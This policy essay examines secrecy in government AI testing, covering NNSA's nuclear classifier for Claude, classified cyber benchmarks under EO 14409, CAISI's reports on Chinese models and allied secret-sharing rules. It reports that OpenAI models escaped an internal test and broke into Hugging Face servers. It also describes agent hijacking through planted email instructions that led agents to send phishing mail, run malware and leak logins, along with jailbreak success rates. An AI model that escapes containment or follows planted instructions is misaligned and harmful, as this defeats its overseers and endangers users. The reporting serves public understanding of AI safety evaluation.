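Most American secrets are secret because an official judged that disclosure would damage national security. The information must also belong to the government or be under its control. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers nuclear information. It defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because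 it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, until the government declassifies it.

Read literally, the definition covers chatbot output. If a commercial model gave a customer a correct detail of warhead design that the US government had never declassified, the answer would immediately be Restricted Data, even though no official had seen it. It is an open question whether the model's weights would also be Restricted Data because they can produce the answer.

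The courts have never settled how far the law reaches into private work. In 1979 the government got a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

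Radiological weapons mostly fall outside this law. A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material with conventional explosives and involves no nuclear reaction, so the government has to protect findings about it through ordinary classification.

### How the nuclear tests of Claude worked

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads, began testing Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) dates the start to April and describes Claude 3 Sonnet as the first frontier model in a top-secret environment. Anthropic dates the formal partnership to February, so the agreement may have come before the testing. The testers worked in a top-secret section of Amazon's cloud, where the Energy Department already had servers, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan*.

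They needed a secure setting partly because a question can be as sensitive as its answer. A weapons physicist who typed a precise question about a warhead into Claude's public website would reveal the information in it.

NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming successive Claude models. They then gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA had written the list at a classification level that allowed the company to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two groups.

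NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to show NNSA its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) from NNSA's examples. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

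In August 2025 Anthropic published the results. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed weapons prompt, these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were about weapons and only about 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%. Even a rate of 1% would matter, because most people who ask about nuclear subjects are harmless. At that rate, if users held 100,000 harmless conversations on such subjects and 100 worrying ones, the classifier would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and 95 worrying ones.

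When Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East. A second step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running.

All these numbers describe the filter, not how much Claude knows about building a bomb. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published that, so outsiders lack even the equivalent of the headline conclusion in the invented Larch test. According to the safety document for its Claude 4 models, Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations itself and receives only "high-level metrics and guidance" from NNSA. The government therefore knows things about Anthropic's product that it may not tell Anthropic.

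The same document is much more open about biological weapons. For example, it reports that people asked to plan how to acquire one scored 63% on average with Claude Opus 4's help, compared with 25% for people with only basic internet resources. Anthropic keeps some biological thresholds and results from the public but shares its complete assessment with its outside testing partners.

### Other companies and agencies

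Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. In October 2024 President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings. A month later the American institute now called CAISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists first members from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

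CAISI's agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST does not mention any nuclear results for these companies' models.

Such arrangements depend on good relations between companies and officials. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, giving them six months to phase it out. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of Anthropic's products. Many agencies still used Claude in some way in September, when the dispute was in court, according to Klare (2026),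 in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. If NNSA stopped testing new Claude models, nobody else with the same knowledge could easily take over.

### Who can mark the answers?

The results of a hacking test are fairly easy to check in any country. If a model writes an exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine, the tester runs it and sees whether it works. But to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, somebody has to know the right answers already. A university group in São Paulo could put 200 questions about bomb design to Claude, count the refusals and check the basic physics in textbooks. If Claude gave a dimension or a material that no textbook contains, the group would have no way to check it, and language models often produce plausible numbers that are wrong.

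NNSA's most valuable secret may therefore be its grading of the model's answers. A would-be bomb maker has the same difficulty as the university group, and he could judge how far to trust Claude's answers from an official statement that it got 31 of 40 questions right. A list of the 31 would be far worse, because he would then know which answers were correct.

A model can still be dangerous without any secret knowledge. As WIRED points out, the original nuclear science is 80 years old, and North Korea built a bomb without help from a chatbot. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged workable. A model that could guide a user through the same literature in a week would be worrying, and any good physics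 department could detect much of that ability. Still, the young physicists needed Livermore's experts to confirm that their design would work.

Eight other states have nuclear weapons, and their scientists can check a model's answers against their own designs. Britain already exchanges nuclear secrets with the United States, but the other seven have no obligation to protect American findings, and several would be glad to know what Claude can do. They have little reason to publish what they learn, since they don't want more nuclear-armed neighbours either. The public Chinese programmes fit this pattern. Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework and Concordia's monitor both cover biological and chemical risks, but neither lists nuclear weapons among its main areas. It is unknown whether China's weapons laboratories test models in secret.

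Such a laboratory could test a downloaded open-weight model in private, or access Claude through an intermediary and risk being noticed. Either way, it could reach the American conclusion independently.

Nuclear secrecy should therefore work fairly well against universities, companies and governments without nuclear weapons, and poorly against states that have them. That failure matters less because those states already have the knowledge the secrecy is meant to protect. The burden of secrecy falls partly on developers, who have to build safeguards against a danger that NNSA can describe to them only in outline.

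### Executive Order 14409

Trump's EO 14409 brought classified testing to advanced cyber capabilities, a subject in which outsiders can check a model's answers. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for these capabilities. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The order's benchmarks do not cover biological or nuclear risks.

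The process determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency and others. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model or does both. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy research group, interprets it to mean that the director does both.

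If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure repair their systems first. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the NSA could give a company a full technical report or just a yes or no. The order creates no right to an explanation and does not mention sharing assessments with allied governments.

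Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant part authorises mandatory licensing of new models. But ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After seeing this, other developers may not feel free to decline. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

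The NSA has not disclosed which companies take part. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies that had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### The framework and the lawsuit

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The White House kept the framework private anyway. An unnamed official told reporters that the administration would not necessarily share unclassified material with everyone.

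On August 4 White House staff went over the document with invited companies, including Nvidia, and open-source models came up. Companies without an invitation learned nothing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Allied governments had no better information. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government might count as a trusted partner, and Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would matter to UK AISI, which reportedly failed to get Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September. Without the text, British officials would have trouble telling whether a company had withheld a model by choice or because Washington required it.

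Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants, and the criteria for access, but expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that the administration has never identified the framework's legal basis.

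The complaint also argues that secrecy slows safety research, and gives a good example. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into servers at Hugging Face. By August 26, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Other laboratories could learn from both publications, but they could not find out whether the government's review tests for the same kind of failure.

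The government released the first documents quickly. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described 132 pages, nearly all blacked out, which revealed little except that two White House technology officials had been involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

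On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four agencies, withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The framework, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is a seven-page document dated July 31. Another seven-page record is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority. The remaining 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have a model early. The first is dated June 25, the day before Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations.

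| Subject | Status | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks and scores | Classified | They concern advanced cyber capabilities |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified | The NSA's director has the decision |
| Text of the framework | "Unclassified" in August; withheld on national security and other grounds in October | Title, date and length |
| Trusted partners | Withheld | Companies received 28 messages about them between June and September |
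| Participating developers | Undisclosed | Three companies reviewed a draft |
| Legal authority | Withheld | The government points to a draft order |

For the framework itself, the government relies partly on the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. This seems to conflict with what the official told reporters in August. The government may have classified all or part of the document later, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

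### The government's reasons

The administration had resisted regulating AI before it issued the order. A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes the change to models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own and at scale. Reviewing such models before release can give defenders some time before criminals get them.

Governments also have good reasons to classify the tests. A hacking benchmark written by the NSA may contain real, unpatched flaws or techniques that the agency uses against foreign networks. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of the training data of later models. If the government published a threshold, rival states would learn which abilities worry American defenders most, and a developer could avoid review by aiming just below it.

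The government says it keeps the trusted partners' names secret because they come from confidential customer lists that companies supplied for national security purposes. Companies might stop volunteering such lists if they became public. A list of everyone with early access to a powerful hacking model would also help anyone trying to steal that access.

The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The government says it cannot release any meaningful part of the 60 pages, but EO 14409 already states that the framework will cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Officials could presumably publish the rules on these subjects and black out any sentence that reveals a threshold.

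Classification will also be less effective for commercial AI models than for nuclear weapons, because a foreign laboratory can run public hacking tests on any model on sale and see whether the exploits work. The NSA's tasks and threshold may stay secret for years, but a model's general ability to attack software may become known soon after its release. Developers in other countries may also build models with the same ability. Klare quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, who thinks China may be closer to its own version of Mythos than many American policymakers hope.

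### One agency as examiner

When tests are secret, fewer people can notice errors in them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Other testers' published results helped the Japanese institute correct its score for GLM-5.3. An NSA team with a similar fault in its software would have fewer outside results to compare with its own, particularly before a model's release.

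Liu would keep the benchmarks classified. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a company left out could learn what it lacked. The centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they could probably resist pressure from OpenAI more easily than pressure from the NSA, whose work they would be checking. Even so, a second team running the same classified test would have a fair chance of catching a mistake in the software.

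## Do governments publish more about rivals' models than about their own?

While the NSA was building its secret benchmarks, CAISI kept publishing its findings on Chinese models. From September 2025 to September 2026, it published at least six assessments of particular models, all of them Chinese, with American models included only for comparison. CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations by early May 2026, so most of its evaluations did not lead to a public report of this kind.

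Its other recent publications do not include a report on an American model. The updates that NIST lists from the first half of 2026 include an agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, another with the agency that runs federal purchasing, and a study of how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The centre has reported on an American model before. In December 2024, under its original name, it published the results of its joint test with UK AISI of OpenAI's o1.

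### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

The first of the six assessments appeared on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and newer V3.1 on 19 benchmarks alongside OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones CAISI had built with academics and federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

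DeepSeek did worse on security. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

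CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The underlying rates are low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts V3.1's rate at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The scores support the first claim for the models CAISI tested, but CAISI had examined only one foreign company, which is far too few to support a claim about foreign AI in general.

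In November 2025 CAISI assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results the next month. It described the model as the most capable yet from China, but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The improvement was larger than this summary suggests on CVE-Bench, one of CAISI's two hacking benchmarks, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, compared with 36.7% for V3.1 and 42.2% for the American open-weight model gpt-oss. On the other, Cybench, it equalled V3.1's 40.0%, far behind GPT-5's 73.5%. The model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI warned that these rates were not comparable with the September ones because they came from a larger set of questions.

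The next report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, disputed the developer's account of its own model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) placed it near GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of the nine used unpublished questions. V4 Pro scored 800 points on CAISI's ability scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high.

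The same report also found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. Depending on the benchmark, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In 2025 CAISI had found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best.

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after the model's release and before its weights were due to be released. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average as 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not reach the top milestone, running any code the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable American models reached it on an average of 20. On the simulated network The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of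 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the American models. Shen, who writes for a Hong Kong newspaper, took the results as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models.

### The pause of June 2026

On June 9, a week after Trump signed EO 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Officials feared that people would use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

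The Journal also described a struggle over who should test models. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the pause.

On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers. He singled out its public comparisons of Chinese and American models and its work on DeepSeek's security flaws, which he said helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. His office released *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) four days later.

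CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17 and its assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23. No official appears to have announced that the pause was over, or that it had applied only to American models. The pause was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order, and the White House didn't finalise the testing framework until August. Unless the Journal's sources overstated the pause, officials must have ended it early, exempted Chinese models or approved the two reports individually.

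CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, which would fit either an exemption for Chinese models or an end to the pause. CAISI was already publishing only about Chinese models before June, so its later record would look much the same in both cases. The timing of the GLM-5.2 report is also ambiguous. CAISI dated it July 8 but quoted Z.ai's market value as of July 17, the day the report was published, so someone was still editing it that day. That could mean the White House was reviewing it, or only that staff were slow to post it online.

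### Do American models get the same treatment?

| Chinese models assessed | Published | American models compared | Weaknesses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 30, 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Hijacking, jailbreaks, state narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 12, 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | State narratives |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | None; capabilities and cost only |
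| GLM-5.2 | July 17, 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Hijacking, jailbreaks, cyber and biology refusals |
| Kimi K3 | July 23, 2026 | Unnamed | Willingness to help with hacking |

The GLM-5.2 report gives the scores of three named American models on nine benchmarks, with margins of error. The Kimi K3 page, published within a week of it, gives only averages for the "most cyber-capable U.S. models". Their ExploitBench average was 76.2%, so at least one of them scored that much or more. The highest score in the GLM-5.2 report was Mythos Preview's 57.2%. CAISI and UK AISI had therefore tested an American model far better at writing exploits than any in the earlier report. They also disclosed that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. They didn't name these models, though a bank choosing between Anthropic and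 OpenAI would want to know which they were.

Even before the June pause, NIST's summary of the DeepSeek study averaged the American models' jailbreak results, but it at least named the models.

The Kimi K3 page discusses safeguards only for Kimi K3, whose refusals did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure the models' full ability, so those runs could not show how well the filters worked.

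The GLM-5.2 report is more balanced. CAISI named the American models in its charts and tested them for hijacking and refusals as the public gets them, with filters on. It ran the Chinese models with no added filters, as a company that downloads the weights would. This comparison is fair for such a company but may not be for a customer of Z.ai's own service, which could have filters. The comparison of R1 with o3-mini in January 2025 had a similar problem.

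GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against it. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

CAISI is about equally discreet about its methods whichever country a model comes from. It says that it tried 30 public jailbreaks on cyber requests and describes the kinds of request it made, but keeps the requests themselves private. The charge of asymmetry is therefore right about which models CAISI chooses to report on, but wrong if it means that CAISI hides all American scores or gives Chinese models different tests. The public has no report on, for instance, which requests get past Opus 4.8's filters, or how much GPT-5.5 could help with a biological weapon without filters.

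### Why CAISI publishes about China

CAISI's instructions explain much of the imbalance in what it publishes. NIST says CAISI's duties include assessing both "U.S. and adversary" systems and looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' products. The DeepSeek study responded to Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The plan gives no such direction for American models, though neither it nor NIST's list forbids CAISI to publish reports on them.

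Its agreements with American developers may discourage it from publishing. They are voluntary, so a company that disliked a report could stop supplying versions with the filters off. Yet the GLM-5.2 report included scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that came from such versions, so the agreements cannot rule out all publication. They may require a developer's consent, or delay publication about its newest models. The Kimi K3 page came out so quickly that there may not have been time to get consent from several companies.

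Ease of access doesn't explain which models CAISI chooses to report on. Open-weight models are easier to test, and CAISI could download GLM-5.2 without asking anyone. But the weights of the American model gpt-oss are just as available, and CAISI has used it for comparison at least twice without, it seems, giving it a report of its own. CAISI also tested Kimi K3 before its weights were due, even though the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the evaluators to a selection of tests.

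Security is a better reason for treating open and closed models differently. Publishing a closed model's flaw before the developer has fixed it mostly helps attackers. The developer of GLM-5.2 cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, so the government can do little except warn defenders. This reasoning also applies to American open models, and it does not justify silence about a closed model after its developer has fixed the flaw. Nor does it explain the missing names on the Kimi K3 page, since readers can already tell from the 76.2% figure how good the best American models are at writing exploits.

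The remaining explanation is that governments gain an advantage by publishing about rivals' models. Lutnick used the DeepSeek study to promote American AI, and CAISI's duties also include guarding against foreign regulation of American technology. The GLM-5.2 report includes Z.ai's revenue and a roughly tenfold rise in its market value since January, which have no obvious bearing on safety. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites a Reuters report that by August the White House was drafting plans to make other countries pick a side in the AI competition. Published evidence of weak Chinese safeguards would help American diplomats persuade those countries to pick the American side.

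Even so, the measurements do not look slanted. CAISI reported V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. According to 日本時事新聞, it also gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench, higher than the 8.7 Z.ai had published for its own model. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, which may explain the difference. Politics seems to have affected which models CAISI wrote about, and how ministers presented the results, more than the results themselves.

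### Warnings and a 72-hour proposal

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework for testing American models was still secret in September 2026. That month, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, which House investigators later used in a public report about Chinese models.

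The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party released that report on November 20. Over seven months, they had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models, reviewed companies' internal evaluations and received classified briefings. They warned that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 would take only a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cited press reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in late September and early October had used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

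The committees wrote that Americans could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. A year earlier, Lutnick had said DeepSeek was far behind. The models had improved a lot since then, so both statements may have been fair when made. But American officials and legislators both advised against using Chinese models, although the officials cited the models' weakness in 2025 and the legislators cited their strength in 2026.

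Part of the House evidence came from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude and chose the attacks, but anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can check the results for that model.

The House report has a public annex on Z.ai and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, followed by a classified one. So American officials also keep secret some of what they know about rivals. The classified annex's contents are unknown, but it seems more likely to contain intelligence about Chinese developers and hackers than benchmark scores, which a foreign laboratory could reproduce.

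The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to publish more about Chinese models, and to do it faster. In a 2026 report it proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, covering weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. It also called for a centre for sharing information on AI threats, alerts from CISA, and joint action with allies. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of the report.

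CAISI has never worked that fast. Its partial assessment of Kimi K3 came seven days after the model's release, while its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking took 31 and 36 days. Three days is enough to run a set of known jailbreaks, but measuring hacking ability properly is much harder, as the Japanese institute found with GLM-5.3. A 72-hour deadline would make governments more likely to publish a faulty first score like the institute's.

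CNAS also found that the public knows more about American models than Chinese ones when it comes to biological weapons, because the most rigorous research on whether AI could help someone make one had left out Chinese systems. A February 2026 evaluation of AI agents, for example, covered only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Yet DeepSeek-R1 had scored 38.6% on the text questions in a virology test where humans averaged 22.6%.

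The translation came from the Chinese journal 文化纵横 (*Beijing Cultural Review*), whose editors wrote in an introduction that the report was a product of confrontational thinking and that readers should approach it critically. They argued that the United States has long used the world's dependence on its software as a weapon, for instance against Russia during the war in Ukraine, and that the spread of Chinese models threatens that power. They also wrote that the talk of security threats serves to lobby the American state to suppress China. Lutnick's remarks make a commercial motive easy to believe. But the editors did not dispute any particular score, and a Chinese laboratory that thought CAISI had treated GLM-5.2 unfairly could run ExploitBench on the same weights.

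### Other governments

Chinese state bodies' published work does not appear to follow the American pattern. CAICT, the institute under the industry ministry, mainly tests Chinese models and leaves out most of their names. But it named R1 in a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, finding that 6% of the model's reasoning involved sensitive categories, ChinAI reports. Shanghai AI Laboratory names Chinese and American models in the same table. No Chinese agency is known to publish a series of critical reports on American models like CAISI's on Chinese ones. A Chinese agency would have less reason to, because the leading American companies do not sell their models to the public in mainland China.

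Chinese officials advertise domestic successes. Two weeks after CAISI published a mixed assessment of GLM-5.2's safeguards, the Beijing government praised the model's standing in international tests in *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026).

Britain and Japan have fewer leading developers of their own to protect, and both name American models. In July 2026, UK AISI published its first analysis of open models' hacking ability, which compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. Its estimate of the gap in 2025 had come from internal evaluations. In October, Japan's institute published a comparison unfavorable to an American model, in which GLM-5.3 reached the most serious class of exploit on eight of the 41 flaws and Opus 4.8 did so on one.

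Chinese developers also name American models when it suits them. By August 16, less than four weeks after the Kimi K3 page appeared without naming the American models on it, Z.ai was saying that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a major cybersecurity benchmark.

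## How can allies exchange findings they do not publish?

A government that decides not to publish a finding can still give it to an ally. The United States and Britain have exchanged secrets since the Second World War. The rules they worked out for intercepted messages and nuclear weapons would also affect how Britain handled a classified test result that CAISI gave to UK AISI.

### The rules for shared secrets

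In March 1946 Britain and the United States signed a secret agreement, now known as UKUSA, to exchange signals intelligence, meaning information taken from other people's communications. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next decade or so, forming the group now known as the Five Eyes. Under UKUSA the partners share intercepts, broken codes, translations and methods by default. Neither Britain nor the United States may deal with a third country on these subjects without the other's agreement. The governments did not publish the text until 2010.

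UKUSA covers eavesdropping, so it doesn't obviously extend to a model's score on a hacking test. A broader 1961 agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom covers classified information in general. The recipient has to protect the information about as well as the sender does, use it only for the agreed purpose, and keep it from other governments unless the sender approves.

Intelligence officers call this last condition originator control. Whoever receives shared intelligence may not pass it on without the originator's consent. This makes governments more willing to share, because they control who sees the information next. When the United States suspended intelligence support for Ukraine in March 2025, it reportedly also told Britain to stop forwarding American intelligence to Kyiv. Britain could still send intelligence it had collected itself.

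The need-to-know rule limits who can read a finding inside the receiving government. An official with the right security clearance may read a document only if whoever holds it decides that the official needs it for a particular job. For a wider audience, the originator can write a sanitised version, which gives the conclusion but hides how the agency reached it. American agencies often put this text below a "tear line", so that the recipient can detach it and circulate it separately.

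### A law for nuclear secrets

Officials can usually approve the release of ordinary classified information to an ally, but they can share Restricted Data, nuclear information that is classified from the moment it is created, only if a statute allows it. In 1946 Congress barred the government from giving nuclear weapons information to any other country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. Congress relaxed the ban slightly in 1954 and much further in July 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The 1958 law allowed the exchange of weapon design information, but only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons.

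The two governments signed the US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. It lets them exchange classified information about designing and making nuclear weapons, and it applies its own form of originator control to whatever one party has received from the other. They made the agreement permanent in 2024.

If America's nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, wanted to tell Britain which of Claude's answers about warheads were correct, this agreement would be the natural route. The answers would go to British weapons scientists, and UK AISI's staff would see them only if both governments agreed that they needed to. Sharing results from the classified hacking benchmarks under EO 14409 doesn't require a special law, so American officials could decide whether and when to give them to Britain.

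### One finding, discovered twice

Suppose that Larch, the invented model that solved 22 of 40 hacking tasks and found an unplanted flaw in a file-transfer component, is an American product and that CAISI ran the test. Officials classify the result. In March, CAISI sends UK AISI a five-page report, with originator control. (If the result had come from the NSA's benchmarks, the NSA would be the originator, and CAISI would need its consent to share the report.)

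Four people at UK AISI read the report because they advise ministers on cyber threats, but colleagues who work on biology do not see it. The institute cannot forward the report to Japan or quote it in a paper. The four want to warn hospitals, so they ask CAISI for a sanitised version. CAISI approves two sentences, which state that AI models can now find flaws in file-transfer software and that organisations should install updates promptly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) can send those sentences to anyone.

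In May another team at UK AISI tests Larch with 35 programs that the team wrote itself. Larch solves 18 of them and finds the same flaw in the same component. Originator control does not cover this result, because the British team got it from Larch and not from CAISI. The rule protects information that one government gives to another, but it does not give a government rights over a fact because it learned that fact first.

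| What UK AISI wants to do | With CAISI's report | With its own result |
|---|---|---|
| Show it to more British officials | Only those who need to know, within any limits CAISI has set | Britain decides |
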